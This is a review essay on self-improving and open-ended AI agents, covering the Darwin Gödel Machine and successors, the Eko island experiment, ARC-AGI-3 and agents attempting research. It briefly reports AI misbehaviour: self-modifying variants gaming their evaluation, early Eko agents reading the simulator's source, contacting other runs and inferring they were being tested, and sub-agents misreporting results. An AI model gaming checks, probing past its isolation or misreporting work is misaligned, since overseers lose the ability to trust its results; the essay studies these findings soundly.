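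The system also relies on self-modification being a coding task, so a higher score on a coding benchmark is some evidence that an agent is better at modifying itself. Few other fields offer this overlap. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not help an agent edit its own code. Even for coding, the score is an imperfect guide, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* acknowledges that some variants gamed their evaluation.

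Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external test, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. They found that nearly all the papers in their survey were bounded. By this distinction, the Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded, despite the variety in its archive.

### Successors that loosen the fixed parts

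Two later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure of a clade, an agent and all its descendants. This addresses the problem of the weak ancestor, since an agent with a poor score can still have productive offspring. Live-SWE-agent evolves its harness, especially its tools, while working on a software problem, so it doesn't need a separate search beforehand.

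Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work, and a meta agent that modifies the program, including its own code. This design replaces the fixed diagnosis step, so the system no longer depends on the overlap between coding and self-modification.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's, which was designed for coding. The researchers then tried two other fields, one in which an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper and another in which it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians of five runs on tasks held out from the search.

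| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, adapted to each field by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong format. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the papers had been accepted. An existing hand-designed reviewer scored 0.630, which is within the hyperagents' confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted wasn't statistically significant in either field. The result is still useful because it means the system did the adapting about as well as the researchers did.

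The robot task also tested whether what the agents had learned would generalize. During the search they wrote rewards for walking forwards, and in the final test they had to write rewards for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. The hyperagents' rewards almost always taught the robot to jump, while the adapted version's rewards often taught it only to stand tall, a local optimum.

Some of the meta agents' improvements, such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, also helped in a third field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Meta agents that had developed on papers and robots produced much better graders within 50 attempts, while the initial meta agent produced almost no improvement. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at making improvements, not just at its tasks. But the models' weights, the tasks and the scoring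 stayed fixed, as did the method for selecting parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues state that the results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a system in which the evaluator evolves alongside the agent and becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. The system's developers argue that a fixed test eventually limits improvement. The university reports impressive results on a number of tasks, but its announcement is promotional. When the test changes, a rising score doesn't by itself show that the agent has improved. The evaluator could also become less accurate as it evolves, as R-Zero's majority answers did, unless something outside the pair keeps it accurate.

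### Two companies built on the idea

Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up led by Richard Socher and Tim Rocktäschel, came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million in funding. It claimed that the fastest path to superintelligence would be AI that "recursively improves itself" through open-ended algorithms. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that the company had not yet published any technical results. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the start-up's lead investors, describes an architecture that teaches AI to improve its own codebase, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

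Recursive bases its argument on an analogy with biological and cultural evolution. Both build up an archive of different discoveries, and the company says neither has a limit. The analogy and the experiments without an archive both support keeping one. The analogy gives less reason to expect unlimited progress, since the original POET also had an archive and still ran out of new terrain.

Recursive published its first results in June. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that Recursive's system beat the previous best on three benchmarks.

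| Benchmark | What the system improves | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Prediction error of a small language model trained on a small budget, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a set level | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed of 235 programs for graphics chips, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

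The first result is equivalent to reaching the same error 1.3 times as fast, and the third closes 18% of the remaining gap. The speedrun improved by less than 3%, although gains are hard to get on a record that many people have already worked on. All three tasks have a fixed goal and a numerical score that other people devised, so they test how well the system searches, not whether it can choose what to search for. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun, cautions that methods found this way may not scale up to real model training. In a talk with the same title as his company's post, Socher (2026) distinguished self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on NanoChat. A better NanoChat score alone can't show which of the two Recursive has built. In July the company announced a $410 million computing agreement with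 Amazon.

Sakana AI, which co-developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, has founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo. The company claims that recursive self-improvement can work with modest computing power, so countries without the largest data centres could build advanced AI. Sakana AI has published more than Recursive, though the work it presents predates the laboratory. This work also includes ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs and, by the company's account, solved a hard optimisation problem with only 150 samples. Another project, LLM-Squared, used a language model to invent a method for training language models. That comes closer to changing a model's weights than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but the announcement doesn't describe a newly trained model inventing the next method.

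Sakana AI's four-phase plan starts with models built for agents and automated research. In the third phase, agents write and verify the code of their own underlying models. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* calls the plan plausible but says there is no proof yet that self-improvement can make up for a lack of computing power. Sakana AI also reports problems from its own experiments, including changes that pass a benchmark but fail in actual use.

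Yang, a researcher whom Der Spiegel (2026) interviewed, sees two obstacles. People still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and the AI is still poor at judging its own results. The Darwin Gödel Machine made some progress on the first, since o1 proposed the changes, but it avoided the second by using tests that people had written. Chen and colleagues add that better tests would not solve the prior problem of choosing what is worth testing.

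## Eko: a coding agent left on an island without a task

Voyager's designers told it to discover as many different things as possible, and the Darwin Gödel Machine worked to raise a benchmark score. A few researchers have removed even these broad aims to see what a language-model agent does when it has to choose for itself. The agent's behaviour then depends heavily on which model it uses.

### Calculators and prime checkers

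*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) adds one step to an ordinary agent loop built around Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Before doing anything else, the model proposes a task for itself. It then plans, writes and runs code, reads the output, and saves notes to a file it can consult in later runs. The prompt also tells it to be curious and to explore the files around it.

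The model solved the tasks it set itself well, but the tasks were dull. Over several runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, a prime number checker, and several programs that test for perfect numbers or squares. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues think the model picked them because they are common in its training data.

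The agent also repeated tasks because it kept poor notes. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or it saved the result without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers had it save each task, the actions it took and the outcome together. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent adjusted its next task but didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

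The model never looked through the files in its directory unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. Nachkov and colleagues suggest that training might help, since the model had not been trained to generate tasks. Their observations are informal and come from a model with only four billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six of that year's strongest models three times each. The prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents could store notes and message a human operator, but they had no world to act in. After ten rounds, seven of the 18 agents had carried out projects, four had designed experiments on their own thinking, and seven had mostly written philosophy about their own nature. All the agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3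 carried out projects, while all those using Claude Opus 4.1 wrote mostly philosophy. One o3 agent invented a variant of an algorithm modelled on ant trails and wrote a simulation to test it. It had no way to run the code, but found four bugs by reading it.

### An island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to a body on a simulated island and called the resulting agent Eko. In the main experiment, 13 copies of Eko running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on identical islands.

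The island has raised platforms of different heights, the tallest being a column called the Spire. It also has twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko can walk to a position, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw an object. It receives a text list of the position, size, shape and colour of everything on the island, but no images. The designers also hid a rule in the simulator that makes new cubes appear if the rock hits something with enough force.

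Each session starts with the message "Begin". Whenever the model ends its turn, the harness replies, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." After an hour, the harness clears the model's context and restores the island to its original state. The agent keeps only its folder of files, which contains a log of past events, a file for knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent has written.

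The researchers also had to isolate the agents from the rest of the computer. In early runs, before they did this, agents read the island's source code or found other runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

### Thirty hours without an assignment

In its first hour, agent 9 decided to climb the Spire and failed. In the next hour it discovered that it could put the rock down as a step, although it had written in its notes that this was impossible. It placed the rock on a neighbouring platform, stacked cubes on it and jumped across. Later it noticed that a thrown rock had produced a new cube, repeated the throw several times to confirm this, and used the extra cubes to spell its name. It accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart in memory of it. After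 the next reset brought the ring back, agent 9 used it as a basketball hoop, then set up ten cubes as bowling pins and threw the rock at them.

Other agents developed different habits. Agent 1 built a monument with eight cubes around it. In its 29th hour, it tried to hop around the whole circle without touching the ground. Agent 12 mostly drew pictures on the ground with the cubes and the ring.

Agent 10 took up juggling and caught one of its own errors. It had written a program to throw two cubes up in turn and catch them, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent realised that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been grabbing each cube again within a fraction of a second, before it had really left. Agent 10 cancelled the record, corrected its notes, added a pause between catches, and completed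 ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. Nobody had told the agent what counted as juggling, so it had to set the standard and apply it. The robot-arm agent in SEAR, by contrast, relied on its own faulty test for hundreds of attempts.

To summarise the agents' behaviour, Cloos and colleagues watched replays and listed recurring activities. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 read the transcript of each hour, divide it into stretches of at least five minutes, and label each stretch with an activity such as "tower", "constellation" or "bowling", with separate labels for resting and working on files. Separately, the same model read each agent's final memory files and noted which activities and techniques the agent had recorded.

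### Did the experience help?

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals, with an hour and a fresh island for each goal. They compared the results with those of 13 new agents that used the same model and prompts but had empty memory files.

| Result on the one-hour goals | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
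| Most such towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that threw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 | fewer than half |
| Height of the tallest tower | similar | similar |

If experience had no effect, the difference in the first row would arise by chance about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Together with the gains on two other goals, this is reasonable evidence that the agents had learned something useful.

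Building a single tall tower was the only goal on which experienced agents did no better than beginners. Cloos and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn the necessary skills within the hour. But two of the experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, lower than any beginner's, so experience apparently made them worse.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of free play, because the control agents had no experience. Agents that had spent 30 hours following instructions to map the island and test its physics might have done as well or better. In SEAR, an agent that could practise the stated tasks did far better than one that had practised only tasks it had set itself. The goals also suited what an explorer would find, because the designers had most of the useful techniques in mind when they built the island.

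Even an hour could be enough for an agent to find the hidden trick. One beginner agent built two towers, concluded that twelve blocks allowed no more, and declared the job finished. It then explored, noticed an extra cube beside the rock, and ended up with five towers.

### Deleting a technique and deleting a mistake

The model's weights never changed, so anything an agent learned had to be in its files. The researchers could therefore delete one piece of knowledge and see what the agent lost. They edited the memories of three agents and ran each original and each edited copy five times on all four goals.

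Agent 2 knew how to make cubes by throwing the rock. After every mention of this was removed from its memory, it built an average of two five-block towers instead of six, and two is the most the original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other goals didn't change significantly, so general memory damage doesn't explain the drop.

Agent 7 had recorded a false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position instead. After the researchers deleted this belief, its tallest tower was significantly higher.

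These edits are more direct evidence of reuse than Voyager's comparison of runs with and without a skill library, because they connect one stored item to one ability. They also answer the doubt LEGO-Prover raised, whose library seemed to help without being reused. But the researchers picked the three agents, and five runs of one agent with the same memory are not five independent cases.

Agent 12 noted as "verified" that jumping lifted it by only two centimetres, and no one corrected it. It advised itself not to waste time on climbing, and in 30 hours it never stood on a raised platform, although the other agents climbed by jumping. Its memory file included an instruction to rewrite any belief that turned out to be wrong, but this couldn't help because the belief discouraged the agent from making the attempts that would have disproved it.

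### A throw the designers didn't know about

Six of the 13 agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it while jumping. The designers didn't know that their simulator allowed this.

Agent 1 found it by following up a failed prediction. Its best upward throw from the ground had reached a height of 19.55. It expected a throw during a jump to reach about 26, but the block reached 32.24. The agent suspected that some of its body's upward speed had carried over to the block. A throw during a jump also starts from a higher point, so a high result alone couldn't confirm this. Agent 1 therefore predicted that a throw on the way down from a jump would not go as high, because the falling body would slow the block. That throw reached only 16.27, lower than the throw from the ground despite starting from a higher point.

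The simulator's code confirms the idea. It sets the velocity of a thrown object to

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the chosen speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ is the chosen direction, $\hat y$ points straight up, and $\vec v_{\text{body}}$ is the velocity of the agent's body. The researchers hadn't asked for the last term. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had added it while writing the island's code for them. Their ignorance of the technique is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, but the agents still had to discover it by experiment, since they couldn't read the code.

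With its notes on the technique, agent 1 could land a block on the Spire in about 60 seconds, compared with 19 minutes without them. But the edited copy got more objects onto the Spire when that was the goal, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

The agents were less careful in explaining effects than in finding them. Agent 9 concluded that a thrown block takes on the full velocity of the body, but the true figure is 35%. Agent 1 called a delay of 0.10 seconds before the throw "optimal" although it hadn't tried a shorter one. Another conclusion was that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the island has no air resistance.

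### Was the curiosity in the prompt?

The agents' folder included a file called SOUL.md, which described Eko as loving exploration and learning and contained the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, attributes much of the humanlike behaviour to this description. The researchers' project page, also titled *Is this Machine Playing?*, openly describes the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal".

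To test the objection, they ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a system prompt that gave little more than the location of the folder and the island's interface. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, but they could easily have missed a moderate one, because they had only five runs and their list records only whether an activity occurred. These agents also still had the memory templates, which contain instructions to mark hypotheses, note the evidence for them, and say what would confirm or refute them. Some of the experimenting may have come from those instructions.

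Agents with other models provide a second check. Five agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt, including SOUL.md, and did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. None of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground, and of all ten agents only one recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. The description of a curious character was therefore neither necessary for varied activity with Opus nor sufficient to produce it with the other models. (These models also ran in different coding assistants, Codex and Kimi Code, which may account for part of the difference.)

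That fits Szeider's finding that each model has its own tendencies, but these don't fully carry over between settings. His GPT-5 agents were among the most productive, and one built a system for organising its own knowledge. An agent that preferred that kind of work would seem idle on an island where only physical activity counts. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about itself when it had nothing else to work on, whereas its successor had cubes to stack on the island.

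### Would the agents have carried on by themselves?

The message to continue is a more serious problem for claims about self-direction. The model often signalled that it was finished, and the harness restarted it every time. The runs without SOUL.md also kept this message. In the main runs, the system prompt described the message in advance and included a warning not to waste time in a loop of replies. The agents sometimes rested anyway. After building a spiral galaxy out of blocks, agent 9 announced that it was resting at the edge and answered the next few messages with a single full stop.

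The hourly resets also helped to keep the agents busy. The researchers introduced them because agents became less active in sessions that ran for several hours and often got stuck doing nothing. A 30-hour run is therefore a series of 30 one-hour sessions connected by notes. The message doesn't tell an agent what to do, so each agent still chose its own activities, but the experiment can't show that the agents would have kept going without the message. The models that replaced Picbreeder's visitors also stopped early unless researchers made them continue.

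### A language model as the observer

Opus 4.7 produced both the behaviour and most of the labels for it. It might describe a vague episode generously, especially if the agent had already given it a grand name in its notes. Cloos and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, but the island's records support some of the claims. For example, the eight agents that recorded climbing the Spire had stood on it. The one-hour tests don't depend on the labels, because they count towers and objects.

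The claim that the agents were playing depends more heavily on such judgments. Cloos and colleagues use four criteria from studies of human and animal play: the player invents its own rules, repeats activities with variations, pretends that objects are something else, and does the activity for its own sake. A language model searched all the runs for episodes that met at least one criterion and found 682, or about 38 per agent for Opus 4.7, 15 for GPT-5.5 and 22 for Kimi K2.6. In a separate comparison over ten hours, Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts without knowing which model had produced each one. It gave Opus 4.7 about five times the total score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, on each criterion, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

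These criteria concern only behaviour. According to UNN, the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu told MIT Technology Review that the models might be playing but the paper doesn't establish it. She wanted more evidence of the mental functions behind the behaviour. Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it’s left alone* similarly notes that the study doesn't show that the agents experience enjoyment or curiosity, a question the researchers leave open.

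One of the lead authors, Antonio Norelli, makes a different claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America of the MIT Technology Review article, he described the missing piece in AI as a machine that can learn without anyone "providing demonstration or rewards". No one provided either during the 30 hours on the island. But the model had already learned from a vast number of human examples, and it drew on them for basketball, sundials and the constellation Cassiopeia. In that respect its choices resemble Qwen3-4B's calculators and prime checkers, though its repertoire is much larger. The throwing technique is better evidence of new learning, because it depended on the island's own code.

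### A new figure every hour

Agent 12 made many figures, including a letter, a spiral, a heart, an anchor, a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. At the start of each session, it read its list of finished figures, thought of a new one, and laid it out with the same twelve cubes and ring. It did this for 25 consecutive hours. Its notes prevented the exact repetition that Nachkov and colleagues had seen, but also made it easy to continue the same kind of project. After watching the first ten figures, an observer could have predicted that the next would be another flat figure made of twelve cubes, though not that it would be an anchor.

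Agent 9 was more adventurous but ended up in the same routine. It made a different pattern on the ground every hour from its 15th to its 30th, beginning with a sundial and a star and ending with constellations.

Cloos and colleagues also count how many different activity labels an agent accumulates over time, but this can't show whether the agent would keep inventing indefinitely. There are only 25 labels, so every agent's count must eventually stop rising. The count can also miss variety within a label, because an anchor and a butterfly both count as a "drawing". The memory files grew at a roughly steady rate throughout the runs, but their length doesn't measure how much of the content was new.

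The timing of individual achievements is more informative. Agent 5 confirmed the throwing technique in its 23rd hour, after abandoning the idea earlier. Agent 1 first had a cube, the rock and the ring in the air together in its 28th hour, and agent 11 first reached the Spire in its 30th. Near the end, some agents were still doing things that were new to them, while others had settled into a routine. It is unclear whether the routine came from the model or from the small world. With so few objects and a reset every hour, no agent could spend two days on a building, and an agent could build on an earlier structure only if it had written down how to rebuild it.

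### Five conditions for curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity. The agents try varied actions and add their observations to their context, but the network that predicts the next word from that context doesn't change. The researchers, who include Jürgen Schmidhuber, want to reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that meet conditions drawn from the older work on prediction error and learning progress.

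1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve during the current episode because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the context window.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

The first four conditions define a curious agent that investigates a subject someone has given it, and the fifth is needed only for open-ended curiosity. The improvement may be stored outside the network's weights, for example in written hypotheses, so Eko's text files don't disqualify it. Amayuelas and colleagues rule out Voyager because it neither scores predictions about the game nor chooses actions based on what it would learn from them. They propose a behavioural test for each of the first four conditions, for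 cases where the relevant computation is hidden inside a model. They don't discuss Eko, but much of the evidence from the island is relevant to these tests.

Eko comes closest to passing the test for lasting improvement. To pass, an agent's predictions must stay accurate after its context is cleared, but stop being accurate if its stored files are wiped too. The agents kept their skills through hourly resets and lost particular skills when the researchers deleted the notes about them. These results are about task performance rather than the accuracy of predictions, although the two are closely connected when the skill is throwing a block to a certain height.

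Some agents also made predictions before acting and compared them with the results, as agent 1 did with its throws. It is less certain whether the predictions improved. After working out the effect of jumping, agent 1 correctly predicted the direction of later results, but its numerical predictions were still poor. It expected a throw from a raised platform to reach about 54, but the block reached 62.03, an error of 13%. Its error was 19% for the surprising throw that started the investigation, but the two throws were made under different conditions, so they can't establish a trend. A proper test would compare experienced and inexperienced agents' predictions for the same set of throws.

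The evidence is weakest on whether Eko acts in order to learn. Agent 1's throw during a fall seems to be an example, since its only apparent purpose was to distinguish between two explanations, but the researchers selected that episode as an illustration, and agent 12 could learn little about the island from its 20th drawing. The proposed test is to offer the agent actions that are equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. That preference should disappear when the signal that rewards learning is switched off. Eko has no separate signal for learning. The nearest equivalent in the study was removing the description of a curious character, which made no clear difference to the range of activities. By the standard that Amayuelas and colleagues apply to models whose workings can't be inspected, Eko's curiosity in this sense has been neither demonstrated nor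 ruled out.

Eko meets the fifth condition better than Voyager does, because nobody told the agents to collect items, climb or study throwing. The island limited what they could investigate, but they chose the questions and sometimes invented the standard for judging an answer, as agent 10 did for juggling. Amayuelas and colleagues also want an agent to refine its questions based on its own predictions. Agent 1 did this when a throw went six units higher than it expected. Agent 12 chose its next figure by checking which shapes were missing from a list.

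## ARC-AGI-3 and shadow evaluations: frontier agents without instructions or a ready-made test of success

Eko's agents had no assignment, so nobody could say exactly how well they had done. Two tests from 2026 do give agents an assignment. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays an unfamiliar game without the usual instructions and has to find out for itself what counts as winning. In the shadow evaluations, an agent gets a real research question without the usual program for evaluating its answer. A frontier model had a nearly perfect score on the games within six months of their release, but the research papers that agents wrote in the shadow evaluations were clear failures.

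### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games that the foundation's own studio built. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided anything that resembled an existing game. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

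The score depends on how many moves an agent needs. If a typical person completes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. But the foundation stops an agent at about five times the human number of actions, which corresponds to a score of 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time before making one.

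Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last five fifteenths. An agent that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and fails the fifth scores $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or 47%. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for unsolved levels by being very quick on the easy ones.

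To set the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it solved every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it selected them, and a typical person would not solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

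### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that matched people on the tutorial (the first level) of every five-level game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7%, so the models either failed most of the tutorials or solved them very inefficiently. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's post on that model.

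ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives two results for the next big jump, 62.7% and 99.9%, from the same model in different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's percentage scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

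| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The adapter's scores are high at every setting, so the 99.9% isn't just the luckiest of six runs. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored far higher in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Its lower scores in the Standard harness were probably due mostly to losing its earlier reasoning between turns, rather than to being unable to work out the games. People taking the test also remember their thinking between turns, so the adapter is a reasonable basis for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because it gives every company's model the same interface.

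Many news reports mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and acknowledges that TNW had made it too.

A harness can also contain people's solutions to the games. In March, the foundation tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed using three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one other game and left it at 0.0% on another. Built-in human solutions don't fit Astra's result, because the adapter isn't specific to these games and the score covers 55 games that the public can't see.

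Training is harder to rule out. The foundation believes that companies' models learned its two earlier puzzle tests by practising on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not the companies intended this. It cites a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' colour code although the prompt never mentioned it. A company could likewise generate practice games. Such practice is less useful because the private games differ considerably from the public ones, but a high score alone wouldn't rule it out.

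### A hidden goal is still a given goal

Astra won without exhaustive search. With maximum reasoning in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An earlier program, which won a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, relied much more on search. It learned which actions changed the picture and explored as many of them as it could, scoring 12.58%.

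In a separate test where Astra could run code, it built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Voyager's designers had to build these habits into their agent, except for checking predictions, which Voyager didn't do.

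These results show that in small, orderly worlds, a frontier agent can explore a place it has never seen, infer the rules and work out what it is supposed to achieve, with less trial and error than most people need. The scores in March had given good reason to doubt this.

However, the test doesn't measure whether an agent can invent a goal. The paper lists goal-setting among the four abilities it tests and defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" from cues in the game and the agent's "own intrinsic drive". But the prompt tells every model, "Your goal is to win", and the designers have decided what winning means, so the agent discovers a goal that they chose. An agent that ignored the exit and experimented with the objects, as Eko's agents did with their cubes, would get no credit for it. ARC Prize's September post describes goal-setting more modestly, as identifying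 target states when rewards are sparse. It also notes that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and says the foundation is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

### Six days with a research question

In research, judging whether an answer is good can be as hard as finding it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents cope with this. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, so agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control these personas. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has shifted away from what the model expects.

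The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, web access, and computing credits for experiments. Each could also ask a fresh copy of the model to review its draft and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The original authors graded the finished papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2 ("Reject") and the one on tables a 1 ("Strong Reject").

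The agents handled the practical work well, repairing faulty computing setups, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete manuscripts. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The human authors also found the literature reviews impressive, and thought the first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

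### What the logs show

Both agents ran into trouble when they first tested those hypotheses, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods and had set aside about 42 hours for exploration. It got a quick positive result from the first method, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tried and rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, then decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this step "a huge leap", because the failure of a few attempts doesn't show that every attempt would fail.

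Kirgis and colleagues trace the pattern to two habits. The agents tried their boldest idea first, and they rejected ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. An agent that does both will tend to end up with one of its least interesting ideas. POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept abandoned branches in an archive so the search could return to them. The agents in this study could launch new copies of themselves without the history of failed attempts. They used such copies for other jobs, but rarely to start over.

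The agents also received plenty of criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, perhaps partly because the reviews mixed the fatal flaws with long lists of small ones. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

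Both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the original deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. The team then gave both agents an extra day to see the best they could do, but neither fundamentally changed its approach. The Picbreeder agents had also stopped early, and Eko's harness had to keep prompting its agents to continue.

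The agents were at least honest about their results. They began with claims that would have appealed to readers, but dropped them when experiments contradicted them. Assistants working for the main agents misreported results five times, and the main agents caught the error each time.

### How far the rejections carry

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they might have preferred their own approach. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers add that they are known for their position in the debate on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. The paper says some of the core team think such rapid self-improvement is unlikely.

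These biases could have lowered the grades, but they probably don't explain the rejections. The agents' own reviewer also judged the papers inadequate, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

The comparison with people is weaker because the original papers took months, and the study has no group of researchers who attempted the same questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use the resources they had and that the main objections concerned the choice of experiments. That is partly fair, but a person with six days might also have settled for a modest negative result. The instructions may also have encouraged the agents to settle for one, since they had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed.

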